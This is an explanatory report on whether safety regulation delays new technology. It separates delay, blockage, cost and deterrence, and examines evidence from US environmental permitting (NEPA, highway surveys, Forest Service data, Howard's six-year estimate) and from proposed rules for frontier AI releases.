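# Does safety regulation delay new technology? Evidence from infrastructure, medicine, nuclear power and frontier AI

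## What does it mean to say that a safety rule delayed a technology?

Safety regulation consists of binding public rules for preventing harm to people or the environment. Such rules govern medicines, aircraft, power stations and pipelines, and several governments have begun to write them for artificial intelligence. Companies and politicians often complain that the rules delay new technology or keep it from the public entirely. The complaint is worth taking seriously because delaying a medicine or a power line can also cause harm. But people who make this complaint can mean different things, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

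In the United States the complaint is loudest about federal permitting, the reviews and permits that a large project needs before construction can start. On 30 April 2026 Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, introduced a bill to shorten the process. His office's press release, *Senator McCormick Introduces Legislation to Address Federal Permitting Chokepoints* (2026), says that permitting slows projects, raises their cost, blocks energy exports and keeps investors from proposing new projects.

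The AI version came a few months later, at a meeting of the G20 economies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, warned governments against an "FDA for AI", an authority that would approve AI models before release as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He predicted that new models would "get stuck in a long queue waiting for approval", according to the IANS report *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20*. He also doubted that the young founders of Meta and Google could have got through such a system. The first objection is about delay, but the second is about products that would never come out because their founders gave up.

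### Late, stopped, dearer or never proposed

Take a gas pipeline that would have opened in 2028 if some particular rule had not existed. Four things can happen to it.

- It opens in 2030. The rule made it two years late. (Those two years are the attributable delay, the gap between the actual date and the date without the rule, all else equal.)
- A state refuses a permit and the developer gives up. This is a blockage: the pipeline is not late, because it is never coming.
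- It opens in 2028 as planned, after the developer has spent an extra $50 million on studies and a new route. The rule made it dearer and delayed nothing.
- The developer looks at the list of permits and puts the money into something else. The rule deterred the project, and no public file shows that it was ever an idea.

Politicians often talk about delay and cost together. When the Senate passed a bipartisan permitting bill by 62 votes to 33 in November 2026, Senator John Barrasso argued that "it takes too long, and it costs too much to build" (CBS News, *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*). He had some reason to combine them, because delay can raise costs. In Broadband Breakfast's *Natural Resources Chairman Says SPEED Act Unlocks Faster Infrastructure Deployment* (2026), Bruce Westerman, who chairs the House natural resources committee, explained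 that wages and material prices rise while a project waits, and customers eventually pay the difference.

A safety rule can raise a project's cost without delaying it. A developer who runs an environmental study alongside the engineering work pays for the study but may lose no time, because a step delays the project only if it lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the earliest possible finish. Developers can also spend money to save time, for instance on a longer and more careful study that will survive a lawsuit. Senator Dave McCormick's office said, without naming a source, that construction costs are 24 to 30 percent higher "when projects are held up". Even if that figure is right, it covers delay from any cause and doesn't show how much of the delay came from permitting.

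Whether a project counts as late or stopped also depends on when someone looks. McCormick's office accuses states of using water-quality reviews to block energy projects through "indefinite delay". A pipeline that has spent six years in review will count as late if the developer eventually builds it and as blocked if the developer walks away, but in year six nobody knows which will happen. A technology can also be blocked without being refused. In 2024 Meta announced that it would release a new version of its Llama model that could handle images as well as text, but not in the European Union. No authority had turned the model down, so a count of refusals would miss this case. Meta's stated reason, published by Axios in *Scoop* (2024), was "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta was citing regulatory uncertainty, or doubt about what the rules are or how officials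 will apply them, which can harm a firm even if the rules turn out to be mild.

Deterrence is the hardest of the four to check. McCormick's office cites an industry report in which nearly 51 percent of manufacturers said that uncertainty over permits discouraged them from investing in new or expanded US capacity. The figure is useful, but these firms would gain from faster permits and were describing investments they did not make. In a milder form of deterrence, developers change a project before proposing it because they expect trouble with permits, as the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley (2026) points out in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*. For example, a developer might route a power line around a marsh, which preserves the marsh but makes the line more expensive. Deciding whether this is a burden or the rule doing its job requires a judgment about values, which data on construction costs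 cannot settle.

Deterrence also distorts measurements of the other three. If the developers of the most contentious projects don't apply, the remaining projects will get through review faster than the missing ones would have, making the process look quicker.

### Where each kind of rule can hold up a release

Under pre-market approval, a firm may not sell or use a product until an authority has cleared it. This is the kind of rule that Sacks had in mind, and it has the most direct grip on a release date, because a finished product can sit waiting for a signature. Two different waits hide inside it. The firm needs time to gather the evidence, and the authority needs time to read it. Sacks compared an AI authority to the US Department of Motor Vehicles, which is a complaint about the second wait, and more staff might shorten that one without any change to the rule. More staff would do little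 for a trial that has to follow patients for three years. (Some of that trial the firm might have run anyway, to convince doctors.)

A technical standard specifies a property that the product must have, such as a limit on a boiler's emissions or a crash test that a car must pass. Any delay it causes comes mainly during design. A product that already meets the standard loses little time, perhaps only what an outside laboratory needs to certify it, while a product that fails has to be redesigned. The delay is longest when the standard changes halfway through the work.

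Procedural review works differently from drug approval. The main American example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of an action before they decide on it. Actions with significant effects require the longest form of study, the environmental impact statement. As Bagley explains, NEPA doesn't require an agency to reduce the harm it finds or to choose the least damaging option. According to The National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026), the Senate bill would confirm this reading and set a two-year deadline for impact statements.

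A review of this kind can hold up a project at two points. First, the agency cannot issue its decision until the study is complete, and even a small project can require several reviews. In Bagley's example, a private developer who needs to put fill material into a wetland must get a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The permit triggers a NEPA review, a review of historic sites and, if an endangered species may be affected, a consultation about wildlife. Second, after approval, opponents can sue on the ground that the agency overlooked an alternative or a risk. Since an agency can always study one more alternative, it has no obvious place to stop, and it cannot be sure beforehand what a judge will find sufficient. So when someone says that NEPA "blocked" a project, they mean that a court set the approval aside or the developer ran out of money or patience, not that an agency rejected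 the project as the FDA might reject a medicine.

One statute can contain several kinds of rule. The Clean Water Act sets standards that limit pollution directly. It also makes many federal permits depend on a certificate that the state can refuse to issue, which in practice works much like pre-market approval.

Disclosure rules require a firm to publish or report information, but the firm doesn't need permission to release its product. Complying takes staff time, and it can postpone a launch if the report is due on launch day and is the last thing ready, or if the firm would rather not launch than disclose the required information. Still, these rules slow releases only a little, and even Sacks, who opposes approval requirements, told the G20 that governments could consider further disclosure requirements and audits for AI.

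Under liability law, a firm releases what it likes and pays afterwards if the product injures someone. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers this to an approval regime. The EU's strict product liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, require an injured person to show a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. Officials cannot hold up a launch under such a law, though the firm's own lawyers can. *Taxonomy of Regulatory Types and Their Impacts on Innovation* (McEntaggart, Etienne and colleagues, 2020) describes how the fear of lawsuits may push a firm towards safer designs or back to "tried and tested" products. Liability may also make customers more willing to buy something new. "Permissionless innovation", the phrase Sacks uses for what made Silicon Valley succeed, can therefore still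 involve considerable delay, but the firm decides how long to wait.

### When the delay is the point

In all of these cases the lost time is a by-product. People who care about the quality of a review would not object if an agency could do it equally well in an afternoon. A mandatory waiting period is different because its purpose is to delay.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, published an outline for AI legislation on 30 November 2026. One proposal, listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build an even more advanced one. Amodei says he wants to slow progress enough for safety work to keep up. Because the rule is meant to cause delay, an objection to it has to be that the wait would add too little safety to justify the delay. That depends on what people would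 do during the wait, and on whether a developer who finishes the safety work in three weeks must still wait the full period.

Amodei's outline also includes independent safety tests, with government power to block a model. Pre-deployment testing (checking a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the company releases it or uses it internally) takes time as a side effect, so the outline contains both sorts of delay. It is hard to say what purpose a single total of days would serve.

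*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) recounts that Sacks had already responded to Amodei's earlier calls to slow down by asking why AI companies need the government's permission to do it. They don't legally need permission, but a company that waits alone may lose its place to a rival. A common waiting period would hold rivals back too, at least those within the law's reach. Others think a wait is far too little. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", a rule intended to block the technology.

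### Deployment and innovation

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, warned that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" (Euronews, 2025). A rule can delay deployment without delaying development. When Meta kept its Llama model out of the EU, it had not stopped building the model, and it planned to release it elsewhere. Development can also be held back without a visible delay in deployment, because a laboratory that drops a line of research in response to a rule may never have set a release date for a product.

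Governments sometimes distinguish between the stages. The G20 ministers' statement of September 2026, which the U.S. Department of Commerce published, deals separately with research and development, bringing products to market, and their adoption.

Deployment delays can be measured in days, but innovation has no such unit, so researchers rely on proxies. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) describe the weaknesses of each in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*. Research spending may include the cost of complying with rules, so it could rise while a firm's engineers invent less. Patent counts vary by industry. Surveys that ask firms about new products have low response rates, and some firms over- or under-report. McEntaggart and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a government requires a long training course for all research staff. Paying for the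 courses leaves the firm less to spend on research now, and the requirement also makes it warier of hiring researchers later. Neither effect would necessarily show up as a delayed product.

### Frontier AI models and their release dates

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software and answering a question about chemistry. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta first trains the model on enormous amounts of text, code and images, using many specialised chips, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The developer tests the model after training, and often during it. The developer's staff may use the model for a while before it is released to customers. Customers then use it through an app or connect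 their own software to it, and some developers let anyone download it.

The word "frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models. A model at the frontier in spring may be ordinary by winter, even if it has not changed, because better ones have appeared.

Developers care about release dates largely because they pay for chips, electricity and researchers before release, and earn most of their income from subscriptions and usage fees afterwards, while customers have no better model to switch to. Sacks told the G20 that AI companies bring out new models every two months, while medicines and aircraft can take years to win approval. (It isn't clear from the IANS account whether he meant each company or the industry as a whole.) Suppose a model would have six months before a rival overtook it. A three-month hold on that model alone would take away half of that time. If the same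 hold applied to every rival, the developers would stay in roughly the same order, and more of the burden would fall on customers, who would wait longer for all of the models.

The date a developer starts using a model internally matters as well as the date of public release. Developers use their own models to help build the next ones, and Amodei's waiting period is aimed at this practice. A 90-day hold on sales lets that work continue inside the company, while a hold of the same length on internal use could also delay the next model, and perhaps the one after it.

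## How can a delay be traced to its cause?

Attributable delay is the gap between the date a project finished and the date it would have finished without the rule. Nobody can observe the second date, so the delay has to be estimated. People who claim that a rule caused a delay often skip the estimate and quote elapsed time instead, which is the calendar time between the start and end of a review or project stage, whatever caused it. The two can differ greatly because the steps of a project overlap.

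### One review, three timetables

Suppose a developer must do three things before starting to build a chemical plant. Arranging the financing takes 26 months, buying the land takes 28, and getting through a safety review takes 30. Construction takes the same time whenever it starts, so each month of delay in starting it delays the plant's completion by a month.

If the developer begins all three on the same day, building can start in month 30, when the review, the slowest of them, is done. Without the review, the developer would still have to wait until month 28 for the land, so the review delays building by two months. Halving the review's length would also save only two months, because the land purchase would then take the longest.

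If the developer instead starts the review only when the financing is in place, the review runs from month 26 to month 56, and building starts then. Without the review, building would again have started in month 28, so this time the review adds 28 months. The rule and the officials' speed are the same in both cases. The late start accounts for 26 of the 28 months, so the next step is to find out who or what caused it.

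The developer may have waited for financing before applying because it didn't want to pay for safety studies until it was sure of the money. Or the authority may accept applications only from firms with financing, which makes the order of the steps part of the regulation. It may also officially accept early applications but have nobody free to read them, which is a staffing problem. A cautious bank can cause the same delay if it won't lend until the review is over, since 30 months of review followed by 26 of financing also end in month 56. In any of these cases, abolishing the review would save 28 months, but running it at the same time as the financing would save 26 of those months and keep the review.

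Sometimes the law requires one step to finish before another begins. On federally funded highways in the United States, a state generally may not buy land until the environmental review is complete, according to TransTech Management's *Causes and Extent of Environmental Delays in Transportation Projects* (2003). The rule is meant to prevent an early purchase from settling the route before anyone has studied the alternatives. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of the Environmental Review Process in Federally Funded Highway Projects* (2012) explains that a state can buy land early with its own money, but may lose the federal contribution if the road ends up somewhere else. If the chemical plant's developer had to finish the environmental review before buying land, building would start in month 58.

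| Order of the steps | Building starts | Start without the review | Attributable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three begin together | Month 30 | Month 28 | 2 months |
| Review begins after financing | Month 56 | Month 28 | 28 months |
| Land purchase begins after the review | Month 58 | Month 28 | 30 months |

The method is harder to apply when two steps finish together. If the land purchase also took 30 months, neither removing the review nor speeding up the purchase would save any time on its own. The developer could correctly say that the review had to be shortened, and the regulator could correctly say the same of the land purchase. The delays attributed to separate causes therefore don't have to add up to the total, and there may be no good answer to what percentage of the delay was due to regulation.

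The delay attributed to a rule also depends on which other requirements would remain without it. Federal agencies use the NEPA process to show that a highway project complies with many other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Accelerating Highway and Transit Project Delivery* (2011) points out that a project that needs a Clean Water Act permit would still need it if Congress repealed NEPA. Even if all the work is recorded in one NEPA file, only part of the time it takes is therefore attributable to NEPA.

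### Reading the files and asking the managers

The most direct way to find a cause is to read a project's schedules, permits and correspondence and rebuild its critical path. This can show what people were waiting for in a particular month, which an average cannot. The work is slow, so researchers can cover only a few projects, and the files can be misleading. The Federal Highway Administration, which oversees federal road funding, described how this happens in a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service. When engineers change a road's design or a town asks for an extra feature, the environmental staff have to redo their studies, and the schedule shows a delay in the environmental department. But someone else made the decision that led to the extra studies, and those studies may not have delayed the road.

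A road widening in Knoxville, Tennessee, one of TransTech's case studies, shows how hard it can be to name one cause of a delay even when the project's history is known. The state had finished a draft environmental study in 2000 when local people asked it to consider sinking the motorway below ground level. The state spent 24 to 30 months studying the idea and found that it would add $25 million to the cost and that there was no workable way to drain the road. The delay was due partly to the law, which requires agencies to stay open to new alternatives, and partly to how late the proposal was made.

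Surveys of project managers are broader. In 2003, TransTech's consultants asked 40 state transport departments about their most recently completed environmental impact statements, and 31 answered. The median statement took 44 months. Eleven departments reported no environmental delay, and the median delay among the other 20 was 12 months. The review of a new airport road in New Hampshire lasted 134 months, of which the state counted 36 as delay. Part of the delay came from a dispute about wetlands, and part from bald eagles that began nesting beside the chosen route at about the time the final study came out.

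The contrast between 44 months and 12 shows why elapsed time shouldn't be treated as delay. But the 12 months are not quite attributable delay either, because the managers were comparing the actual review with a smooth one rather than with no review. In Kansas, the state had already spent two years on a shorter environmental assessment and expected to finish the full statement within a year. It took 37 months, and the state reported a delay of 24. That number depends on whether one year was ever realistic. The rule may have delayed the project by more than 24 months if the review was holding up the land purchase, or by less if the state had no money to build.

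Survey answers also depend on who is asked and which answers are allowed. TransTech told state managers to leave out delays caused mainly by funding, contracts or staff workload, so its survey could not have found that money was the main problem during a review. The Federal Highway Administration asked its own field staff for the main reason each slow review had taken so long. They named lack of funding in 18 percent of cases, local controversy in 16 percent and low priority in 15 percent. State managers have some reason to blame environmental agencies, and federal staff who approve the reviews have some reason to blame a state's budget.

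Even when respondents answer honestly, the ranking of causes can depend on how they are grouped. The Congressional Research Service lists funding, controversy and priority as the top three reasons in the federal survey. But four smaller categories (slow responses from environmental agencies, protected species, historic sites and wetlands) add up to 25 percent, more than any of the top three, so critics and defenders of regulation could both quote the survey correctly.

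### Comparing times, places and exceptions

Researchers who want to study many projects usually compare elapsed times. A federal environmental impact statement begins with a published notice and ends with a signed decision, so its duration is easy to calculate for hundreds of projects. These comparisons can show whether reviews are getting longer or whether one agency is slower than another, but they are much weaker evidence about what causes delays. A road that cuts through a city or a marsh needs a longer review and is also harder to design, pay for and build, so long reviews and late roads would go together even if reviews never delayed a road.

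Researchers can try to compare only projects of similar difficulty, but difficulty is hard to measure. Cost is an obvious stand-in, but in TransTech's sample its correlation with the length of the review was only 0.2. The recorded length of a review is also unreliable. It still counts the time when a state shelves a project for a year to spend the money elsewhere, which exaggerates the time spent on environmental review. It can also leave out work done before the official start, as it did with the two years of earlier assessment in Kansas.

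A natural experiment handles this problem better. Researchers look for an event or boundary that developers don't control and that puts some projects under a stricter rule but not other, similar ones. The designation of critical habitat for endangered species may do this. If the two groups were alike beforehand, the rule probably caused any later difference between them. The result applies to that rule and those projects, and it can still be misleading if developers saw the change coming and moved their projects.

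Emergency repairs show how fast a bridge can physically be built, but they mostly can't show how much ordinary rules delay other bridges, because too much else changes along with the lighter review. In 2007, builders reopened a burnt motorway connector in the San Francisco area in 26 days. When a barge brought down a bridge in Oklahoma in 2002, the replacement took 65 days. Other bridges take years. But after a collapse, funding becomes available, the project gets top priority, and few neighbours object to replacing a bridge that was already there. Builders can often also put the same structure in the same place, which leaves less to review. The Federal Highway Administration drew much the same conclusion from its own study of a rebuilt bridge.

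Comparisons between jurisdictions have a similar weakness. Howard (2015), in *Two Years, Not Ten Years*, observes that Texas sped up permits for wind farms and has more than double the wind capacity of California, where permits are harder to get. Faster permits may well have helped, but Texas also has a great deal of windy, open land. A fair comparison would have to account for that, as well as for power lines and electricity prices. Researchers could better isolate the effect of permits by tracking both states before and after one of them changes its rules, to see whether the gap widens.

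For consumer technology, outsiders can rarely read the files. Researchers can instead collect companies' public statements about late or missing products and sort them by the reason given, as they have done for AI models that came late to Europe. This shows what companies blamed and when, but not whether the blame was fair. A company that isn't ready to launch may blame an unpopular regulator, while one that is negotiating with the regulator may say nothing. An internal launch schedule from before the dispute would be better evidence, as would a release soon after the regulator clarified the disputed point.

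All of these designs have trouble with projects that are missing from the record. TransTech surveyed only projects that had received a final decision, so it missed any road that a state gave up on halfway through or that was still stuck in 2003, and those may have been the worst cases. A sudden drop in proposals after a rule change may hint at projects that nobody proposed, but a recession can also cause such a drop.

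Counting only the months spent in review can also overstate the delay, because it ignores any time the review saves later. Review can save time when, for instance, planners discover a problem before construction begins or settle a dispute that would have gone to court. The Congressional Research Service notes that nobody can measure this saving well.

### The six years of "avoidable delay"

A 2015 report by Philip Howard, a lawyer who chairs Common Good, a group that campaigns for simpler government, has long featured in the American debate about permits. Its best-known figure is a cost of more than $3.7 trillion from a six-year delay in starting public projects. The six years are an assumption ("we assume that the avoidable delay on major projects is six years"), equal to the difference between an eight-year approval process and the two years that Howard thinks approvals should take. He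 took the two years from Germany and Canada, which he says generally approve major projects within that time, including environmental review.

The eight years are harder to trace. Howard says that there is "little cumulative data" and offers several examples. The Federal Highway Administration had put the average approval time for major highway projects at over six years. Interstate power lines commonly took five to ten years. The approval process for raising the roadway of the Bayonne Bridge, between New Jersey and New York, took five years even though the project kept the existing foundations. Subtracting Howard's two-year target leaves a little over four years for the highway average and three for the Bayonne Bridge. These differences can't be read as delay caused by the approval process, because they don't account for what else the builders were waiting for.

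For roads and bridges, Howard took the 45 percent of congestion costs that come from recurring causes such as too little capacity, about $45 billion a year, and multiplied it by six years. He added the cost of emissions from the wasted fuel and a 30 percent rise in construction costs, for a total of $427.8 billion. For railways, he multiplied $200 billion a year in freight bottleneck costs, also by six, which gives about a third of the $3.7 trillion. He called the estimates rough and argued that dividing them by two or three would not change the conclusion.

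In 2017 the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for Congress, examined Howard's report in a memo titled *Questions regarding the report Two Years Not Ten Years*. Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, who used it to attack Howard's report, said that Peter DeFazio, the committee's senior Democrat, had requested the memo. It deals with three questions.

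Howard had written that permitting was a bigger obstacle than money. The memo reviewed the outside studies he cited and found none that listed permitting as a primary barrier, while a shortage of funds was the common theme. This criticism is fair but limited, because several of those studies were written to argue for more spending and would not be expected to focus on permits.

The paper found no evidence for the assumption of a six-year delay. It noted that there is no standard timetable for judging whether a project is late, and that large projects stop and restart for many reasons. It also examined Howard's examples, including a desalination plant near San Diego whose opponents had repeatedly gone to court. Press reports indicated that they had sued under state law, and such a plant doesn't normally need a NEPA review.

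The authors objected that Howard, in his $427.8 billion estimate, had attributed to permits what his sources gave as the cost of investing too little. The 45 percent figure was the share of congestion that recurs, not how many road projects were waiting for approval. Some remedies for recurring congestion, such as better control of traffic on ramps, need little or no review. Even if every permit had been granted, the country might not have had enough workers and materials to do all the repairs at once.

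The memo is convincing on its main point, that Howard had not shown a six-year delay, let alone one caused by regulation. It goes too far in claiming that he provided no anecdotal evidence, since it says elsewhere that he provided a limited amount. The lawsuit in the desalination example was brought under state law, so it gives Congress no reason to amend a federal statute, but for the people waiting for water it is still a delay under an environmental rule. The lack of evidence for a six-year delay also doesn't show that there was no delay, and most of the highway managers in TransTech's survey reported some.

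*Debunking the False Claims of Environmental Review Opponents* (DeGood 2017), written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, estimated the loss on roads and bridges at $13.8 billion, about a thirtieth of Howard's figure. DeGood argued that only 4 percent of highway projects need a full impact statement and that recent statements had taken 3.6 years, which leaves 1.6 years to save. His 3.6 years is an average of yearly medians, which a few extremely long reviews would barely change, so it isn't directly comparable with Howard's average of six. DeGood corrected several of Howard's inputs but kept his method of subtracting two years from an elapsed time, and he didn't establish how many of those roads would have opened sooner.

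Howard's explanation of why reviews take so long is stronger than his arithmetic. He argues that agencies keep studying because no official has the authority to decide when they have covered enough. He reports that for the Bayonne Bridge, choosing the lead agency took six months and deciding what to study took most of another year. Each of these waits has a specific cause, and a researcher could check them against the dates when the design and funding were ready.

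He repeated the six-year figure at a House hearing after the memo came out. In *Statement of Philip K. Howard*, Howard (2018) raised the cost to nearly $3.9 trillion, though he also called the government's funding plans inadequate and asked for a higher fuel tax or a charge on miles driven. His 2025 Manhattan Institute report still cites the 2015 calculation.

### A checklist for claims of regulatory delay

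- When would the project have finished without the rule, and how does anyone know? A target date or a foreign average doesn't answer this.
- What else was unfinished when the review ended?
- Who decided when the review would start, and could it have started earlier?
- Which rule required the step, and which government made it?
- Who is naming the cause, what do they stand to gain, and which answers were they free to give?
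- Which projects are missing because their developers abandoned them, are still waiting or never applied?
- Did the review save any time later, in court or on the building site?

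## Why do environmental reviews take so long?

Most American complaints about slow permits concern environmental reviews under NEPA. The law's critics and defenders agree that agencies could finish these reviews faster. Critics think reviews are slow because the law demands too much, but defenders think a review often just stays open while a project waits for money, staff or a finished design.

### Three levels of review

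An agency first decides how closely to review a proposed action. If the action is routine and normally does no significant harm, such as repairing a trail, the agency can apply a categorical exclusion, which lets it go ahead after checking that nothing about the case is unusual. If the agency can't tell whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment. The assessment ends either in a "finding of no significant impact", sometimes on condition that the developer reduces the harm, or in a decision to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), the longest form of review.

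An agency starts an environmental impact statement (EIS) by publishing a notice of intent and asking the public, other agencies, states and tribes what it should study. It then drafts a statement comparing the proposal with other ways of achieving the same purpose and with doing nothing. After taking public comment, it publishes a final statement and then a record of decision. If the project changes or important new information turns up, the agency may have to write a supplement.

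The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has estimated that 95 percent of reviews are exclusions, nearly 5 percent are assessments and fewer than 1 percent are impact statements. The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, found that impact statements took an average of 4.5 years and a median of about 3.5 years from 2010 to 2018. On average, agencies took 2.6 years, more than half of the total, to release a draft to the public. The final statement took another 1.5 years, and signing the decision took about five months.

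The US Forest Service, which manages the national forests, is one of the few agencies that record how long reviews take at every level of review. In *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (2022), Ruple, Pleune and Heiny analysed 41,194 decisions that the agency completed between 2004 and 2020.

| Level of review | Decisions | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest tenth took at least |
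|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 33,443 | 30 days | 112 days | 481 days |
| Environmental assessment | 6,881 | 133 days | 445 days | 1,306 days |
| Environmental impact statement | 870 | 395 days | 1,007 days | 2,415 days |

Review times at the different levels overlap a good deal. One exclusion in ten took longer than the median assessment, although exclusions are meant to get routine work approved quickly. Each level also has a long tail of very slow cases, which is why exclusions took 209 days on average, almost twice their median.

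Jamie Pleune, a law professor and one of the Forest Service study's three authors, emphasized the short reviews in her testimony to a House subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Professor Jamie Pleune* (2023), she pointed out that only 2 percent of the Forest Service's decisions needed an impact statement and that at least 28,552 decisions took less than 1.2 years each. She is right that the usual review is short. But counting decisions gives a repaired trail the same weight as a copper mine, and people who complain about permitting are mostly thinking of mines, roads and power lines.

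Nearly all of the evidence on causes comes from reviews that agencies finished under older rules. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment, though agencies can extend them. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations, first issued in 1978, and left each agency to follow its own procedures. That May, the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* to defer to agencies about how much a review must cover and in what detail. Agencies must still study environmental effects beforehand.

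### What separates a slow review from a fast one?

Researchers have had little success predicting how long a NEPA review will take from the kind of project and the depth of the study. This suggests that NEPA's requirements don't determine how long reviews last.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluating the Performance of Environmental Streamlining* describes two attempts. For the first, consultants sampled highway projects from NEPA's first 30 years. Impact statements took a median of 3.0 years and a mean of 3.6. The mean was a little over a quarter of the 13.1 years that projects took on average from the start of development to the end of construction. This share measures elapsed time rather than delay caused by the review, though much of that time may have held projects up, since states usually had to finish the review before buying land.

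Several features went with longer reviews in this sample. Projects that needed a federal permit to fill wetlands or other waters took 4.3 years on average, against 2.4 for the rest. Those that needed a special approval to use parkland or historic sites took 4.7 years, against 2.8. Projects with three or more meetings between agencies took about two years longer than projects with fewer. (The meetings probably weren't to blame for all of this, since officials meet more often when a project is in trouble.)

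The consultants then tried to confirm these factors using all 250 highway impact statements that agencies completed between 1995 and 2001, but mostly couldn't. Only the approval for parks and historic sites had a noticeable effect in both analyses, and in the newer data it wasn't statistically significant. The consultants suggested that social and economic conditions and local attitudes might matter more than anything they had measured.

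Ruple, Pleune and Heiny studied far more reviews. Their regression model, which estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others constant, included the level of review, 43 kinds of activity, the nine Forest Service regions and the year the review began. They left out projects begun after 2016, because only the quick ones would have finished by 2020. These factors together explained just 25 percent of the variation in how long reviews took. The region mattered more than they had expected, even though every region works under the same statute.

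Ruple and colleagues take this as a sign that many delays come from outside NEPA. They argue that similar projects would take similar amounts of time if the law were the only source of delay. But few critics claim it is, and the other 75 percent of the variation is unexplained. Some of it may come from staff shortages, and some from organised opposition or from an official's fear of a lawsuit, which the Forest Service's database doesn't record and which NEPA could well have produced.

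To identify the causes of delay, the researchers used government reports and other research on three slow kinds of decision: land exchanges, oil projects and forest plans. They found shortages of staff and expertise, unstable budgets, changes in the market, applicants who were slow to send information, and the requirements of other laws. These explanations are plausible, but they don't come from the regression. The Forest Service, which could benefit from a finding that agencies need larger budgets, paid for part of the research, though the researchers say that no funder had any control over the analysis.

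GAO found similar causes of delay for mines in a 2016 report, which Pleune summarised for the subcommittee. Between 2010 and 2014, the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management, which manages most other federal land, approved 68 mine plans. They processed 55 percent in under 18 months and 63 percent in under two years, but six plans took more than four years. GAO's main explanations were that agencies lacked staff, expertise or technology, that mining companies submitted vague applications or changed their plans, and that agencies coordinated badly when several laws applied. The figures exclude pending and abandoned plans.

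Comparing offices within one agency gives better evidence of what causes delays. In 2012, the Bureau of Land Management took an average of 228 days to process a permit to drill for oil or gas, according to figures from the Interior Department's inspector general that Pleune cites. Its offices in Buffalo, Wyoming, and Miles City, Montana, took more than 300 days. Five offices took fewer than 100, and Anchorage averaged 37. Most offices had nobody in charge of moving applications along. Two offices that had someone in that role, in Colorado and New Mexico, took about 110 days. Pleune concludes that environmental standards cannot explain the variation, because every office applied the same ones.

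She is probably right about the variation, although the wells and the workloads may have differed too. The law applies equally in Buffalo and Anchorage, so it can't explain why Buffalo was so much slower. It could still have caused some of the delay, because neither office could have kept a driller waiting without a permit requirement. Judging by the offices with a manager, better organisation could cut the 228 days by around half. The law may still be responsible for the other half, at least for drillers who had a rig ready.

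Officials explain the delays differently depending on what they are asked. In TransTech Management's survey of state highway departments, managers could choose among seven causes of environmental delay, all connected with the review. They blamed the choice of alternatives in 39 percent of projects and complicated technical studies in 35 percent. The technical studies caused longer delays, with a median of 10.5 months against four for the choice of alternatives. In another survey, which Ruple and colleagues quote from the Congressional Research Service, respondents at the Defense Department, the Interior Department and the Forest Service attributed delay to factors "outside the NEPA process" between 68 and 84 percent of the time. The answers are hard to reconcile because TransTech's survey excluded funding and workload, which account for many of the outside factors.

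TransTech asked separately about the other stages of each project. Managers reported delays in the environmental stage for 65 percent of projects, in final design for 37 percent of those that had got that far, in buying land and moving pipes and cables for 28 percent, and in construction for 19 percent. On this evidence, highway projects were delayed most often during the environmental review. Several projects hadn't finished construction, however, so some of their later delays were still to come.

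### The critical habitat experiment

The best-known evidence that NEPA doesn't slow decisions comes from a disagreement between two courts. When the government lists a species as threatened or endangered, it usually also has to designate critical habitat, the areas essential to conserving the species. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the far west, ruled that these designations don't need a NEPA review. A year later the Tenth Circuit, which covers states such as Colorado, New Mexico and Utah, ruled that they do. After that, wildlife agencies followed much the same procedure everywhere, except that they added a NEPA review for species with habitat in the Tenth Circuit's states.

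Critical habitat designations under the Endangered Species Act (ESA) look like a natural experiment, because judges rather than officials or developers decided which ones would get a NEPA review. In *Does NEPA Help or Harm ESA Critical Habitat Designations?*, Ruple, Tanana and Williams (2020) collected 643 designations from 1999 to 2017 and found completion times for 607. The 36 with a NEPA review took an average of 596 days from the proposed rule to the final one, 93 days less than the 689-day average for the 571 without a review. The median was also shorter for reviewed rules, at 383 days compared with 413.

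Pleune told the House subcommittee that this was "some evidence" that the structure of a NEPA review shortens decisions. She didn't add that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226), which Ruple and colleagues say in their article. If NEPA made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up by chance more than a fifth of the time. The averages and spread in the article give a 95 percent confidence interval from about eight months faster with NEPA to about two months slower.

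Hawaii makes the comparison between designations with and without NEPA even less reliable. About half of the 607 designations were for species that live only in Hawaii, and these took 875 days on average. According to the paper, this is probably mainly because the agency likes to combine many Hawaiian species in one rule. Hawaii is outside the Tenth Circuit, so all these slow designations fall in the group without NEPA. The paper compares Hawaiian species with the rest, but treats this as a separate question from NEPA.

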